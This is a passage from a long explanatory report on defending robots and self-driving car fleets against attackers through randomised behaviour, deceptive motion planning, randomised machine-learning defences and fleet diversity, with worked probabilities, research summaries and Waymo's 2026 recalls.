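Paruchuri and colleagues offer three algorithms for a single machine, one using a non-linear program and two using linear programs, which are generally easier to solve. They also describe a method for teams, whose members need to be unpredictable to outsiders without confusing each other.

A delivery robot with two routes shows the trade-off. One route takes 10 minutes and the other 12, and the operator limits the average travel time.

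| **Longest average allowed** | **Share of trips on the slower route** | **Entropy** |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0% | 0 bits |
| 10.2 minutes | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 10.5 minutes | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 11 minutes | 50% | 1 bit |

The first small delays add the most unpredictability. Making trips 2% longer on average gives almost half the maximum entropy, and making them 5% longer gives about four-fifths.

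But higher entropy doesn't always mean better protection. The coin flip in the two-gate example has the highest possible entropy and concedes twice as much as the best odds, which have only 0.81 bits. Entropy gives every wrong guess equal weight, although some targets matter more than others. An operator that knows what an attacker wants should use a security game instead. In a later paper, *Coordinating randomized policies for increasing security of agent systems*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues similarly choose their method according to what the defender knows about the adversary.

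A patrol can also look random at each location but become predictable once an attacker has seen part of it. Suppose a guard flips a coin to choose between a loop past gates A and B and a loop past C and D. Each gate has an even chance of a visit, but anyone who sees the guard at A knows that C and D are unguarded. In *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2018) describe this problem in nature reserves, where attackers can watch patrollers in some areas and infer the rest of their route. They propose maximising the entropy of the defender's whole strategy. They prove that this is extremely hard to compute in general, but give efficient methods for some special cases.

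Other researchers have tried to limit what an observer can infer from a machine's behaviour. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) describes some of this work as adding noise to the rewards a system pursues or to the record of where it has been, and some as minimising the information that leaks to the observer. Kim and colleagues object that making the observer uncertain may not be enough. A burglar who can't tell exactly when a car's owner leaves home may still be able to tell that the house is empty at noon.

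### Misleading an observer

Their alternative is deception. Randomisation leaves an observer unsure, while deception tries to make him believe something false.

*Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that hides which of five destinations a vehicle is heading for. It builds on RRT*, a standard planner that tries random points on a map, links them into a tree of possible paths and keeps improving the links to find a short path. Short paths make the destination easy to guess, because a vehicle that drives straight towards a place is probably going there.

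Their version, Adversarial RRT*, gives a discount for misleading stretches of path. Each metre costs

1 − αD

where D measures how misleading that part of the path is and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much deception matters. If α is 0.6 and D is 1, a metre counts as only 0.4 metres, so the planner will accept a detour. To estimate D, the planner uses a neural network that guesses the destination from the path so far. One version rewards paths that leave the network torn between all five destinations. The other rewards paths that make it confident in a wrong one.

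The researchers tested the planner in simulation against a separate neural network trained on 40,000 near-optimal paths. Averaged over the whole journey, the network identified the correct destination 46% of the time for ordinary RRT* paths. The version of the planner that pointed to a wrong destination reduced this to 10%, with paths within 16% of the optimal length. The version designed to make the destination ambiguous reduced it to about 17%. Paths from RRT, an older planner that does not optimise path length, also made the destination harder to identify but were 40% longer than optimal.

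In a delivery test, an equally fast pirate vehicle started near the middle of the map and headed for whichever destination the observer thought most likely. The delivery arrived first on 52.8% of ordinary paths and 75.4% of deceptive ones. On a larger map, with a simulated drone, deception was less effective and lengthened paths more. The observer's accuracy fell from 47% to 19%, and the paths were 29% longer than optimal.

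A blind guess among five destinations would be right about 20% of the time, so on the small maps the observer did worse than guessing. It did so even on the plain RRT paths, which weren't designed to mislead. This suggests that part of the effect came from training the observer only on efficient paths, which led it to misread others. An observer also trained on deceptive paths would probably do much better. Nichols (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, acknowledges that the observer did not account for deception and leaves testing against one that does to future work.

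Kim and colleagues consider an adversary who infers a system's goal by watching its actions. They distinguish three kinds of deception: leading the adversary to any wrong conclusion, leading them to a particular wrong conclusion, and making a real and a false goal look equally likely. All three kept at least 98% of the reward the system could have earned without deception.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated computer network with five agents, some real and some decoys, and the adversary had to pick out a real one. When the system tried to make a particular decoy look real, the adversary chose it in all 100 runs, and the system lost about 0.05% of the reward. But Kim and colleagues had set the decoys' rewards at 1% of the real agents', so a decoy could behave oddly and lose almost nothing, which probably explains much of why the loss was so small. A delivery company would have to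 pay for decoy vans, and a robotaxi that drove towards the wrong destination would delay its passenger. The simulated adversary also didn't expect deception.

Stronger deception sometimes worked less well. In one test of the first kind, the adversary never found the real agent at a moderate deception setting but found it in 42 of 100 runs at a higher setting.

Patrols can use decoys too. *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* proposes "scarecrow" robots, which look like the others but can't detect anyone. They may deter an intruder who mistakes them for working robots, but not one who has learned to tell them apart.

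Deception therefore depends on keeping the method secret, whereas randomisation doesn't. The intruder at the two gates can know the operator's whole method and still gain only 0.75 on average. But someone who knows that a van tends to set off towards the wrong destination can allow for this when predicting where it will go.

### How randomised plans fail

An operator can get the odds wrong by misjudging what an attacker wants. Suppose the company with the two gates believes the first is worth 2 to an intruder instead of 3. By the same calculation, it would guard that gate two-thirds of the time. The intruder would then attack the first gate and expect to gain 1, the same as against a fixed guard whose position he knew, so randomising would not have helped the company.

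Manual overrides can also make a randomised schedule more predictable. Officers at Los Angeles could force or forbid a checkpoint, which they sometimes needed to do because they had information that ARMOR lacked. But people are bad at behaving randomly, so frequent overrides would shift the schedule back towards the officers' own habits. ARMOR warned them when they overrode a likely choice or forced an unlikely one, but left the decision to them.

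Computers have a different weakness. Most produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who has the formula and the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. Agmon and colleagues suggest that patrol robots could turn together by sharing a seed, but an intruder who discovered it could predict every future turn. If the seed were the time of day in seconds, there would be only 86,400 possibilities. Each coin flip the intruder observed would rule out about half of those left, and around 20 flips would usually identify the right one. A generator designed for cryptography, with a long seed that the operator keeps secret and changes regularly, avoids this problem.

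Randomising sometimes fails because the options are too limited. Choosing among three routes from a depot offers no protection if they all cross the same bridge, since the gang will wait there. Similarly, random turning helps the robots on the 100-metre fence only if an intruder needs between about 13 and 25 seconds to get through. There is always a section that no robot can reach in time to stop a faster intruder, however they turn, and robots that never turn will catch a slower one anyway. Outside that range, an operator would do better to buy another robot or a stronger fence.

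The most damaging failure is a leaked schedule. ARMOR's users could see up to a week of deployments on one screen, which helps with planning shifts but would also help an attacker who obtained a photograph of it. At the two gates, an intruder who knows where the robot will be tonight gains 1 on the three nights in four when it guards the first gate, and 3 on the other. That averages 1.5, which is twice the loss the operator had planned for and more than it would lose with a fixed guard that everyone knew about. If the intruder sees the schedule on more than one night in three, the operator would be better off not randomising. The operator can reduce this risk by making each draw as late as possible and showing it only to the people or machines that must act on it.

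## Randomising driving decisions near other people

A van that chooses its route at random can still stop for everyone it meets. Some researchers would also randomise the decision to stop, because a car that never puts anyone at risk may never get through a crowd. The same idea could apply to how early a car brakes, or how large a gap in traffic it waits for before turning (gap acceptance).

### Sequential chicken

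In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) turned the game of chicken into a series of choices. A car and a pedestrian move along lines of squares towards the point where their paths cross. On each turn, they simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing down loses time, and a collision is far worse.

If the car is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x squares away, their choices lead to one of four new positions, each with its own value v:

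| | **Pedestrian slow** | **Pedestrian fast** |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Car fast** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The value of the current position is each side's expected payoff at the equilibrium of this table. Solving the game means working backwards from the collision. When the two sides are level, the equilibrium is a mixed strategy. Each side generally becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither has yielded. Once only one of them slows down, the other goes first.

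*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) presents randomised driving decisions as a solution to the "freezing robot problem", in which a vehicle that yields to everyone gets stuck. Their car occasionally refuses to yield, and in an even smaller share of encounters it hits someone. Fox defended the idea in a British consultation on automated vehicles, and the Scottish Law Commission quotes him comparing the threat of a collision to nuclear deterrence. He said a car would hardly ever carry out the threat, but its programmers must include some small probability that it will.

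Human drivers already pose the threat of not yielding, so programming a car to do the same occasionally is less outlandish than it sounds. A car that failed to yield in one of every thousand encounters might well be safer than the drivers it replaced.

But the operator would be knowingly adopting a policy that sometimes hits people. In the single-choice game described earlier, each side went ahead once in a thousand encounters, so they collided once in a million. A fleet of 100 cars, each with 30 such encounters a day, would on average have one collision about every 11 months.

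The sequential model also makes collisions harder to avoid than they really are, because neither side can stop. Three squares from the crossing point, the two collide if both go fast or both slow down. Each should therefore slow down about half the time, which makes them collide about half the time. A real robotaxi would stop, and so would most people, judging by the experiment in which Soni and Fox had pedestrians cross in front of a small autonomous car. The model predicted that people would yield about half the time in the last metre, but nearly all of them did.

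To let their car play the game, Soni and Fox had to hide pedestrians from its ordinary collision-avoidance software and rely on the safety operator to stop it. They didn't compare the car with one that always yielded, so the experiment doesn't show that randomising its decisions helped it make progress.

To set the odds, an operator would also have to know how much people fear a collision. According to Camara and Fox, pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing about three seconds, while people facing a virtual car behaved as if almost no time saving could justify one. Soni and Fox programmed their car to treat a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds, but its human opponents behaved as if it were equivalent to losing three.

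### Milder penalties

Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions undesirable and unethical, and propose replacing them with a less harmful penalty that is imposed more often. In the single-choice game, a pedestrian benefits from stepping out only if the chance of a penalty is below 1/C, where C is the ratio of the penalty to the benefit of going first. To deter pedestrians, a penalty 1,000 times the benefit needs to follow one attempt in 1,000, while a penalty four times the benefit needs to follow one in four.

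The options they mention include sounding the horn, spraying water, and driving uncomfortably close. They have studied the last using proxemics, the theory of personal space, which puts a person's "personal zone" at 0.45 to 1.2 metres.

Penalties this mild hardly need to be random, though. The car could sound its horn at everyone who blocked it for ten seconds, and the operator could publish the rule. This would deter more people than sounding the horn a quarter of the time, and it would be easier to test. Randomisation is useful mainly when a penalty is too severe to impose often. Neither approach would do much to deter someone who came intending to throw eggs at the car.

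The British consultation asked whether a car should ever "edge through" pedestrians in a way that risked injuring anyone who didn't move. Of 125 respondents, around 60 were strongly against it and around 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions. Wayve, which develops self-driving software, thought edging through would probably be necessary in most city centres. Others worried about people who can't see or hear the car coming, or can't get out of its way.

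### Who bears the risk, and who knows about it

As in Osório and Pinto's model, a car that decides at random must sometimes take the more harmful action, mostly against people who meant no harm. Some of them, such as a toddler or someone who has fallen over, can't respond to a threat.

A threat also deters only people who know about it. If a car refuses to yield once in 1,000 encounters, someone who has stepped out in front of 500 cars has a 61% chance of never having seen a refusal, in which case he will reasonably conclude that the cars always stop. The operator would have to announce that they sometimes don't, or wait for the news to report a casualty, and visitors to the city might still not know.

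### Motion that other people can read

Honest road users need to predict what a car will do too. Roboticists distinguish two qualities that help them, a distinction that *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) credits to Dragan and colleagues. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects of a robot whose goal he already knows. It is legible if he can quickly work out the goal from the motion. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, write this as

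predictable: choose the motion s that maximises P(s | g)

legible: choose the motion s that maximises P(g | s)

where g is the robot's true goal. A robot heading for the left of two neighbouring doors is predictable if it drives straight there. It is more legible if it swings left early, even though the path is longer.

Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a hallway while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot's motion signalled either its destination or which side it would pass on. People moved more smoothly when it signalled the side, especially if it updated its choice as they moved, and they found it more competent and less demanding. In a second study, also with 45 people, signalling through motion helped even distracted people to move smoothly, although their ratings of the robot didn't consistently reflect this.

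Pedestrians also rely mostly on a car's movement when deciding whether to cross, according to research reviewed in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*. They can take braking as a sign that the car is giving way. In *Effect of vehicle external acceleration signal light on pedestrian-vehicle interaction*, participants correctly recognised that a car was slowing down 94% of the time, but that it was speeding up only 67% of the time. A signal light raised the second figure to 100%. A car that slowed down and then randomly selected "go" would therefore speed up, which people recognise less reliably, just after seeming to invite them to cross.

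None of these experiments used a vehicle that behaved randomly, so they can't show how much harm randomness would do. A random choice can also be easy for people to read if the robot makes it early and sticks to it. For example, if a robot and a person in a corridor keep stepping to the same side, the robot could break the tie by picking a side at random and clearly moving towards it.

Near a car, the draw has to come while the other person can still react. Camara and Fox define a "trust zone", in which a pedestrian can no longer get out of the way but the car can still stop. For a car with speed v, width w and reaction time t, and a pedestrian walking at speed u, the zone lies roughly between

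vt + v²/(2μg) and vw/u

where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a car two metres wide travelling at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a friction of 0.7. If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, the zone runs from about 9 to 14 metres in front of the car. A random decision made there gambles with someone who can do nothing about the result. An earlier, clearly visible decision is safer for pedestrians, but it also lets an attacker see which cars will yield and wait for one of them.

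### Blame after a crash

After an ordinary crash, an investigator can ask whether the car should have braked. If the car was programmed to brake in, say, 999 of every 1,000 such situations, it may have followed its program exactly when it didn't brake. The investigator then has to ask who set the probability of not braking, and whether any probability above zero was acceptable.

Camara and Fox warn that a court might treat a collision caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated, so a resulting death could be murder instead of manslaughter. This is their suggestion and not settled law, but a company would probably struggle to call such a collision an accident.

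The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum sees the effect of chance on blame as an advantage. He says in an interview in Orange's *Randomness* that drawing lots doesn't erase harm but takes the machine out of moral judgement. He is discussing crashes in which the car has to hurt somebody. When the car could simply stop, the draw itself creates the danger, and the people who programmed it are still open to moral judgement. According to the Scottish Law Commission's summary of the British consultation, 89% of those who answered thought a regulator should be able to penalise the organisation behind a driving system if the system does something that would be a crime for a human driver.

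### An attacker who can try again

If randomisation cuts an attack's chance of success to 10% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| **Attempts** | **Chance of at least one success** |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

This matters only if the attacker can afford to fail. Suppose each failure leads to his arrest with probability c, and he carries on until he succeeds or is caught. His overall chance of success is then

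0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9c).

| **Chance of arrest after each failure** | **Chance of eventual success** |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

The same defence is nearly useless in the first row and quite good in the last. The man in Denver is close to the first row, since about 30 incidents have led to no charges. Someone planning to rob one particular van may be close to the last row, because a failed ambush would alert the operator.

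Randomisation is unlikely to reduce the success rate of many attacks even to 10%. A person who stands in front of a robotaxi currently stops it every time. To reduce that to 10%, the car would have to drive at them nine times out of ten.

### Randomised defences in machine learning

Researchers have studied randomised defences in detail for programs that classify images. An attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the program misclassifies it. A randomised defence alters each picture at random, for example by adding noise, before the program classifies it. This is meant to stop the attacker from preparing for the altered version, which he hasn't seen.

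In early work on other kinds of classifier, *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) found that adding randomness made spam filters and intrusion detectors harder to fool. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a way to attack randomised classifiers, called expectation over transformation. The attacker samples many random versions of a picture and adjusts the original so that it fools the classifier on average across them. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), attacks tailored to each defence, including this method, defeated all three randomised defences tested.

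Some defences have resisted attacks better. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that a randomised classifier correctly identified 81% of one set of images normally and 30% under attack. On another set, its accuracy fell from 89% to 6%. AutoAttack, a standard set of test attacks designed for programs without randomness, made the defence look stronger than it was.

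Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, compared three randomised defences with versions that reused the same random numbers every time. If a fixed version classifies a picture correctly once, it will do so however often the attacker submits it. A random version that is right with probability p is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor". When they tested randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of a picture, the random version did worse than the fixed one against repeated attempts.

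Fixing the random numbers usually only slightly weakened protection against more sophisticated attacks. The exception was a defence called DiffPure, whose accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when it always used the same noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, and rotating through three matched the original accuracy, so DiffPure benefited from varied noise, but the variation didn't need to be random.

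Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts take little effort and carry little risk, and that the attacker needs only one success. Someone who wants to obstruct a fleet every day needs to succeed repeatedly. If he finds a scene that always traps a car with a fixed rule, he can expect 100 successes in 100 attempts, compared with about ten if the scene traps a randomised car 10% of the time.

An operator could combine the two approaches by making each random draw once a day instead of at every encounter. Repeating a failed trick would then not help the attacker until the next day's draw, but a successful trick would keep working until then.

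### Testing a car that decides by chance

A tester can run a simulated scene once to see whether a car with no randomness passes, but if the car decides by chance, the tester has to estimate how often it fails. To be 95% confident that a dangerous outcome happens less than once in 1,000 runs, the tester needs 2,995 runs without one. Testing 500 scenes would then take about 1.5 million runs instead of 500. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs per scene.

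A tester with access to the software can save time by forcing the car to take each option in turn. This becomes harder when the car makes many choices in a row. Soni and Fox's car could choose again every half second, so it could make 20 choices in a ten-second approach, giving more than a million possible sequences. Many would never occur, because the contest ends once one side yields, but the tester still has to work out which ones matter.

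Randomness also makes it harder to search for weaknesses. Lucas and colleagues show that a tester can search systematically for small changes to a picture that fool a fixed classifier. A tester could similarly move a simulated pedestrian a few centimetres at a time until the car made a mistake. If the car behaves randomly, it may have avoided a mistake at a given position only by chance.

Real cars never behave in a perfectly repeatable way, because sensor readings and traffic vary, so track tests already need repeating. Deliberate randomness makes the cars' behaviour even less repeatable. Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* sets a standard for autonomous vehicles that includes behaviour "guaranteeable to all concerned parties", and randomness makes that standard harder to meet.

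After a crash, an investigator may want to replay the recorded sensor data through the car's software. If the software draws new random numbers, the car may brake in the replay when it didn't on the road. The car therefore has to record either the seed or each number it drew, along with the options it chose between and their probabilities. With a cryptographic generator, recording the numbers is safer, because a stolen seed would reveal future draws too.

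### Choosing only among safe actions

An operator can avoid many of these problems by randomising only among actions that pass the same safety check. The planner would discard every path that broke a hard limit, as usual, and then choose at random among the remaining good ones. It might wait one, two or three seconds before setting off, or stop three, four or five metres from an obstacle. In the British consultation, the firm Apollo Vehicle Safety made a similar distinction between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting a car touch someone.

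Actions that pass the same safety check may still differ in risk. Suppose the check allows up to a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone. If one action is at that limit and another has a risk of one in ten million, choosing between them with equal odds makes the average risk 5.5 times that of the safer action. The operator should therefore also require every option to be nearly as safe as the best one, so that the main drawback of randomising is a little lost time.

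Testing also becomes easier, because if every available action is safe at every step, the tester doesn't need to know how often the car chooses each one. The car can choose before it moves, so people nearby can still tell from its movement what it is about to do.

This kind of randomness makes it harder to carry out attacks that depend on exact timing or position, such as the simulated attack on an overtaking car. Similarly, if a van picks at random from three equally safe stopping places, a robber waiting at one of them has a one-in-three chance of meeting it.

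Choosing randomly among safe actions can't deter anyone from stepping in front of a car, because none of those actions would hurt them. An attacker can also remove the car's options by changing the scene, for example by putting cones on every side of a robotaxi so that it has no actions left to choose between.

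## Varying behaviour across a fleet

A fleet can be hard to predict even if no car acts randomly, as long as different cars follow different decision rules. For example, some cars might always wait two seconds before setting off, while others always wait three. Both kinds are equally easy to test, and an investigator can replay their crashes without a record of random numbers.

The simplest form of fleet diversity is to run several variants of the driving software at once. An operator can also keep changing what its cars run so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date, an approach security researchers call moving-target defence. Within one car, several neural networks can process the same scene and vote on what it contains, although a fleet whose cars all carry the same set of networks is still a monoculture. Cities also have some unplanned variety, because rival companies write their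 own software and one company may run two generations of hardware at once.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo filed four recalls in 2026 that show how far a weakness reaches in a monoculture. All of them concerned ordinary failures, not attacks.

The first recall followed an incident involving a single car. On 20 April, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the flood in San Antonio, Texas. In May, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), recalling 3,791 vehicles and estimating that 100% of them had the defect.

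The June recall followed incidents in which Waymos drove into freeway work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases and refers to others. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing the ramps once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane seven times on 18 May. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and again estimated that all of them had the defect.

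This estimate means that every car ran software that could make the mistake, not that every car would have driven into every work zone. By contrast, when a manufacturer recalls cars because of a badly made part, often only some of them contain one. Twelve of the 13 entries fell on two days, as one would expect if identical cars kept meeting the same closures, although human drivers can also follow one another past a bad sign.

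Waymo filed the other two recalls on 19 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One again concerned closed freeway lanes, after 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November that caused no collisions or injuries. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying a police officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer.

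The June update had evidently not solved the problem of closed lanes. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips nationwide. A few incidents took the whole fleet off freeways because Waymo had no group of cars it knew to be free of the flaw.

A monoculture is also quick to repair. On the day of the flood, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and the restrictions applied to every affected vehicle at once. It began installing the June update on the 16th and had reached every driverless vehicle by the 29th. On 6 November, before it filed the recall, it finished updating how the cars respond to police directions.

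The recalls also suggest that newer hardware alone adds little diversity. The flood defect and the November defects affected both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The June recall covered only the fifth generation, but it was limited to cars that could use freeways without a driver, so it doesn't show that the sixth was immune.

### How far one attack reaches

Suppose that a fleet contains k variants in equal numbers and an attacker develops an attack on one of them. It works on every car that runs that variant, which is 1/k of the fleet. Let t be the transfer rate, meaning the share of the remaining cars on which the attack also works. It then reaches

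1/k + (1 − 1/k)t

of the fleet. With four variants, this is 25% if the attack never transfers and 70% if t is 0.6.

| **Variants** | **t = 0** | **t = 0.07** | **t = 0.6** | **t = 1** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% | 64% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 60% | 100% |

The reach can never fall below t, so extra variants soon stop helping. If t is 0.6, going from four variants to 100 reduces the reach only from 70% to 60%, and the operator must maintain 25 times as many variants. The operator would do better to make a few variants that differ a lot.

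The transfer rate depends heavily on the kind of attack. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, measured it for programs that classify images. They trained a neural network and altered pictures slightly until it misclassified all of them, then showed the pictures to a separately trained network with the same design. The second network misclassified about 7% of the road signs, about 7% of the handwritten digits, and 17% of the pictures of animals and vehicles. At those rates, if a fleet were split evenly among four variants, an attack built against one variant would work on between 30% and 38% of the fleet.

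These figures are for pictures with changes that a person would hardly notice. When Song and colleagues made larger changes to the animal and vehicle pictures, more of the attacks transferred. Attackers who don't mind being noticed, like the man who egged Waymos in Denver, can therefore expect a higher rate.

Some attacks also transferred poorly between the commercial traffic sign recognition systems that Wang and colleagues tested. Drivers benefited from this variety, although the systems' makers had not intended it to confuse attackers.

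The cone on the bonnet, by contrast, worked on both Waymo's cars and Cruise's. For someone who stands in front of a car, t is 1 by design, since no responsible operator would release a variant that kept going. Fleet diversity can protect cars from attacks that exploit a peculiarity of one program, but not from attacks that exploit something every safe car has to do.

Some interaction attacks fall in between because they depend on a particular distance or interval. In Fossa and colleagues' overtaking simulation, knowing the four-second timing would have been less useful against other cars in the fleet if those cars had switched after three or five seconds.

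### Whether separate programs fail separately

Fleet diversity might also limit accidental flaws like those behind the recalls. Suppose each of four variants independently has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all four have one is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

An operator with a single program faces a 10% chance that every car is flawed. With four variants, the operator is much less likely to have a flaw in every car, but more than three times as likely to have a flaw in at least one variant. The average share of flawed cars is 10% either way, so diversity doesn't make the average car safer.

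The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose 5% of situations are so difficult that all four development teams get them wrong. In the rest, the teams make mistakes independently, often enough to bring each variant's overall chance of a flaw to 10%.

| | **One program** | **Four independent variants** | **Four variants with some shared mistakes** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every car has the flaw** | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
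| **At least some cars have it** | 10% | 34% | 23% |
| **Average share of cars with it** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A small chance that variants share a mistake makes a fleet-wide flaw 500 times as likely as it would be if their flaws were independent. This removes most of the benefit of using several variants, although four variants still halve the risk compared with one program.

Researchers have known since the 1980s that separately written programs often share mistakes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), a set of technical notes by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), summarises a NASA-funded experiment with a missile detection algorithm, using data that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. It also summarises a later study of programs from a software competition with many thousands of entrants. On average, using two different programs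 made a failure 10 to 100 times less likely than using one.

This is a large improvement, but much smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently. If one program failed once in 10,000 attempts, two programs that failed independently would fail together once in 100 million. With an improvement of 10 to 100 times, the two programs would instead fail together between once in 100,000 and once in a million attempts.

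One explanation from Bloomfield and colleagues is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so developers who have never met make similar mistakes. Driving surely has many such parts. A confusingly placed ramp closure sign may mislead any company's software, and every company's software has to judge from a moving car whether water is shallow enough to cross.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend varying the training data, network designs and development tools, and measuring how often the resulting systems fail together. This is expensive, so an operator would be tempted to change only a few distances and delays in one program. That might be enough to upset an attacker's timing, but variants that shared the same perception software would probably all fail to recognise the same roadworks.

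### How an attacker recognises a variant

Variants can conceal a car's behaviour only while outsiders can't tell which one it runs. Suppose a fleet is split evenly among four variants, and the best available attack works 10% of the time on the first, 20% on the second, 30% on the third and 40% on the fourth. An attacker who can't tell them apart succeeds 25% of the time on average. An attacker who can tell them apart will wait for the weakest variant and succeed 40% of the time. If the operator put the strongest variant in every car, either attacker would succeed only 10% of the time.

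An attacker can sometimes tell which variant a car is running by looking at it. This is possible when an operator gives each hardware generation its own decision rules, because a new generation usually has different sensors and often comes on a different model of car.

Driving behaviour can also reveal which variant a car is running. If four variants wait one, two, three and four seconds before setting off, anyone with a watch can identify them at a stop sign. In general, an attacker needs only two well-chosen yes-or-no observations to tell four variants apart. The operator can make this harder by having the variants differ only in unusual situations, but the variation would then protect the cars only in those situations.

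Number plates make it even easier to work out which variant a car is running, because the plate stays with the car. Anyone who identifies a robotaxi's variant can post it online with the plate number, and people who pool their observations could soon have a list of the whole fleet. The operator could reassign the variants at random every night. With four variants, yesterday's list would then be right for only about one car in four. An attacker could still test a car on the spot before doing anything to it.

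Official crash reports could also reveal which variant a vehicle was running. NHTSA allows operators to hide the software version in these reports, and an operator with a diverse fleet has a stronger security reason than most to do so. If it did, the public could not compare the variants' crashes.

An attacker who can't identify a car's variant may still succeed by trial and error. If he has prepared a trick for each of the four variants and they are equally common, he can try the tricks in turn and will need 2.5 attempts on average. This is practical for persistent attackers, but someone planning to rob a particular passenger may have only one attempt, and he can't choose the car. If the operator assigns the variant at random when the passenger books, and the robber's trick works on only one variant, he fails three times in four.

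### Changing the target

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, compare moving-target defence to the shell game, in which a player guesses which of three shuffled cups hides a pea. The designer has to decide what to move, how and when. The aim is to make attackers waste time gathering information that soon becomes useless.

Cho and colleagues sort the techniques into shuffling, diversity and redundancy. Reassigning four variants among the cars every night would be shuffling. An attacker could no longer use a list of number plates to tell which car runs which variant, but one who has studied all four variants would still know everything the fleet can do. The operator has to keep producing new variants to make that knowledge out of date.

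In computer networks, a defender can often change things that ordinary users never notice. For example, a computer can change its network address so that an attacker's traffic goes to the wrong place, while the website it hosts looks the same. Cho and colleagues cite a survey of cyber defence experts that covered 39 techniques. Those rated best for cost and effectiveness randomise where a program sits in memory or how the computer encodes the program's instructions, and neither is meant to change what the program does.

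The operator of a self-driving car has less that it can usefully vary. Randomising the memory layout might keep out a hacker, but it wouldn't stop an attacker with traffic cones, who only needs to know how the car drives. To make his knowledge out of date, the operator has to change the driving itself, and every change could affect safety.

The time this takes also favours the attacker. If the operator introduces a new variant every fortnight and an attacker needs two days to learn it, the attacker has useful knowledge on 12 days out of 14, or 86% of the time. A fortnight is optimistic, as Waymo took almost that long just to install its June update, which it had already written and tested.

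Perception software could change faster. Song and colleagues propose that each car make its own image classifiers after it leaves the factory. The car adds random noise to the weights of the factory's network, then retrains the network until it is accurate enough. It repeats this to produce several different networks and can replace the oldest ones whenever its computer is idle. Retraining 20 networks to recognise road signs took about 45 minutes on a small computer suited to vehicles, so an electric car could do it while charging overnight.

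This comes close to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the factory network, the training data and the full method, and lacks only the random numbers. They call the new networks a "quasi-secret", because someone who knows the factory network still knows something about the networks derived from it. They measured the 7% and 17% transfer rates on networks trained from scratch. Networks that start from the factory version may stay closer to it and share more of its weaknesses.

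They contrast this with an earlier design that picks one of three to six networks at random for each image. An attacker with copies of all of them may be able to make a single picture that fools every one. When each car makes its own networks, the attacker has no common set to copy. An owner could extract the networks from his own car and build an attack on them, but it would work on a neighbour's car only when it transferred to that car's networks.

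Song and colleagues' networks only classify images. They might prevent a few stickers from making a car mistake one road sign for another, but they don't help against an attacker who stops a car with a real traffic cone, because the car stops when it recognises the cone correctly.

### Evidence from power grids

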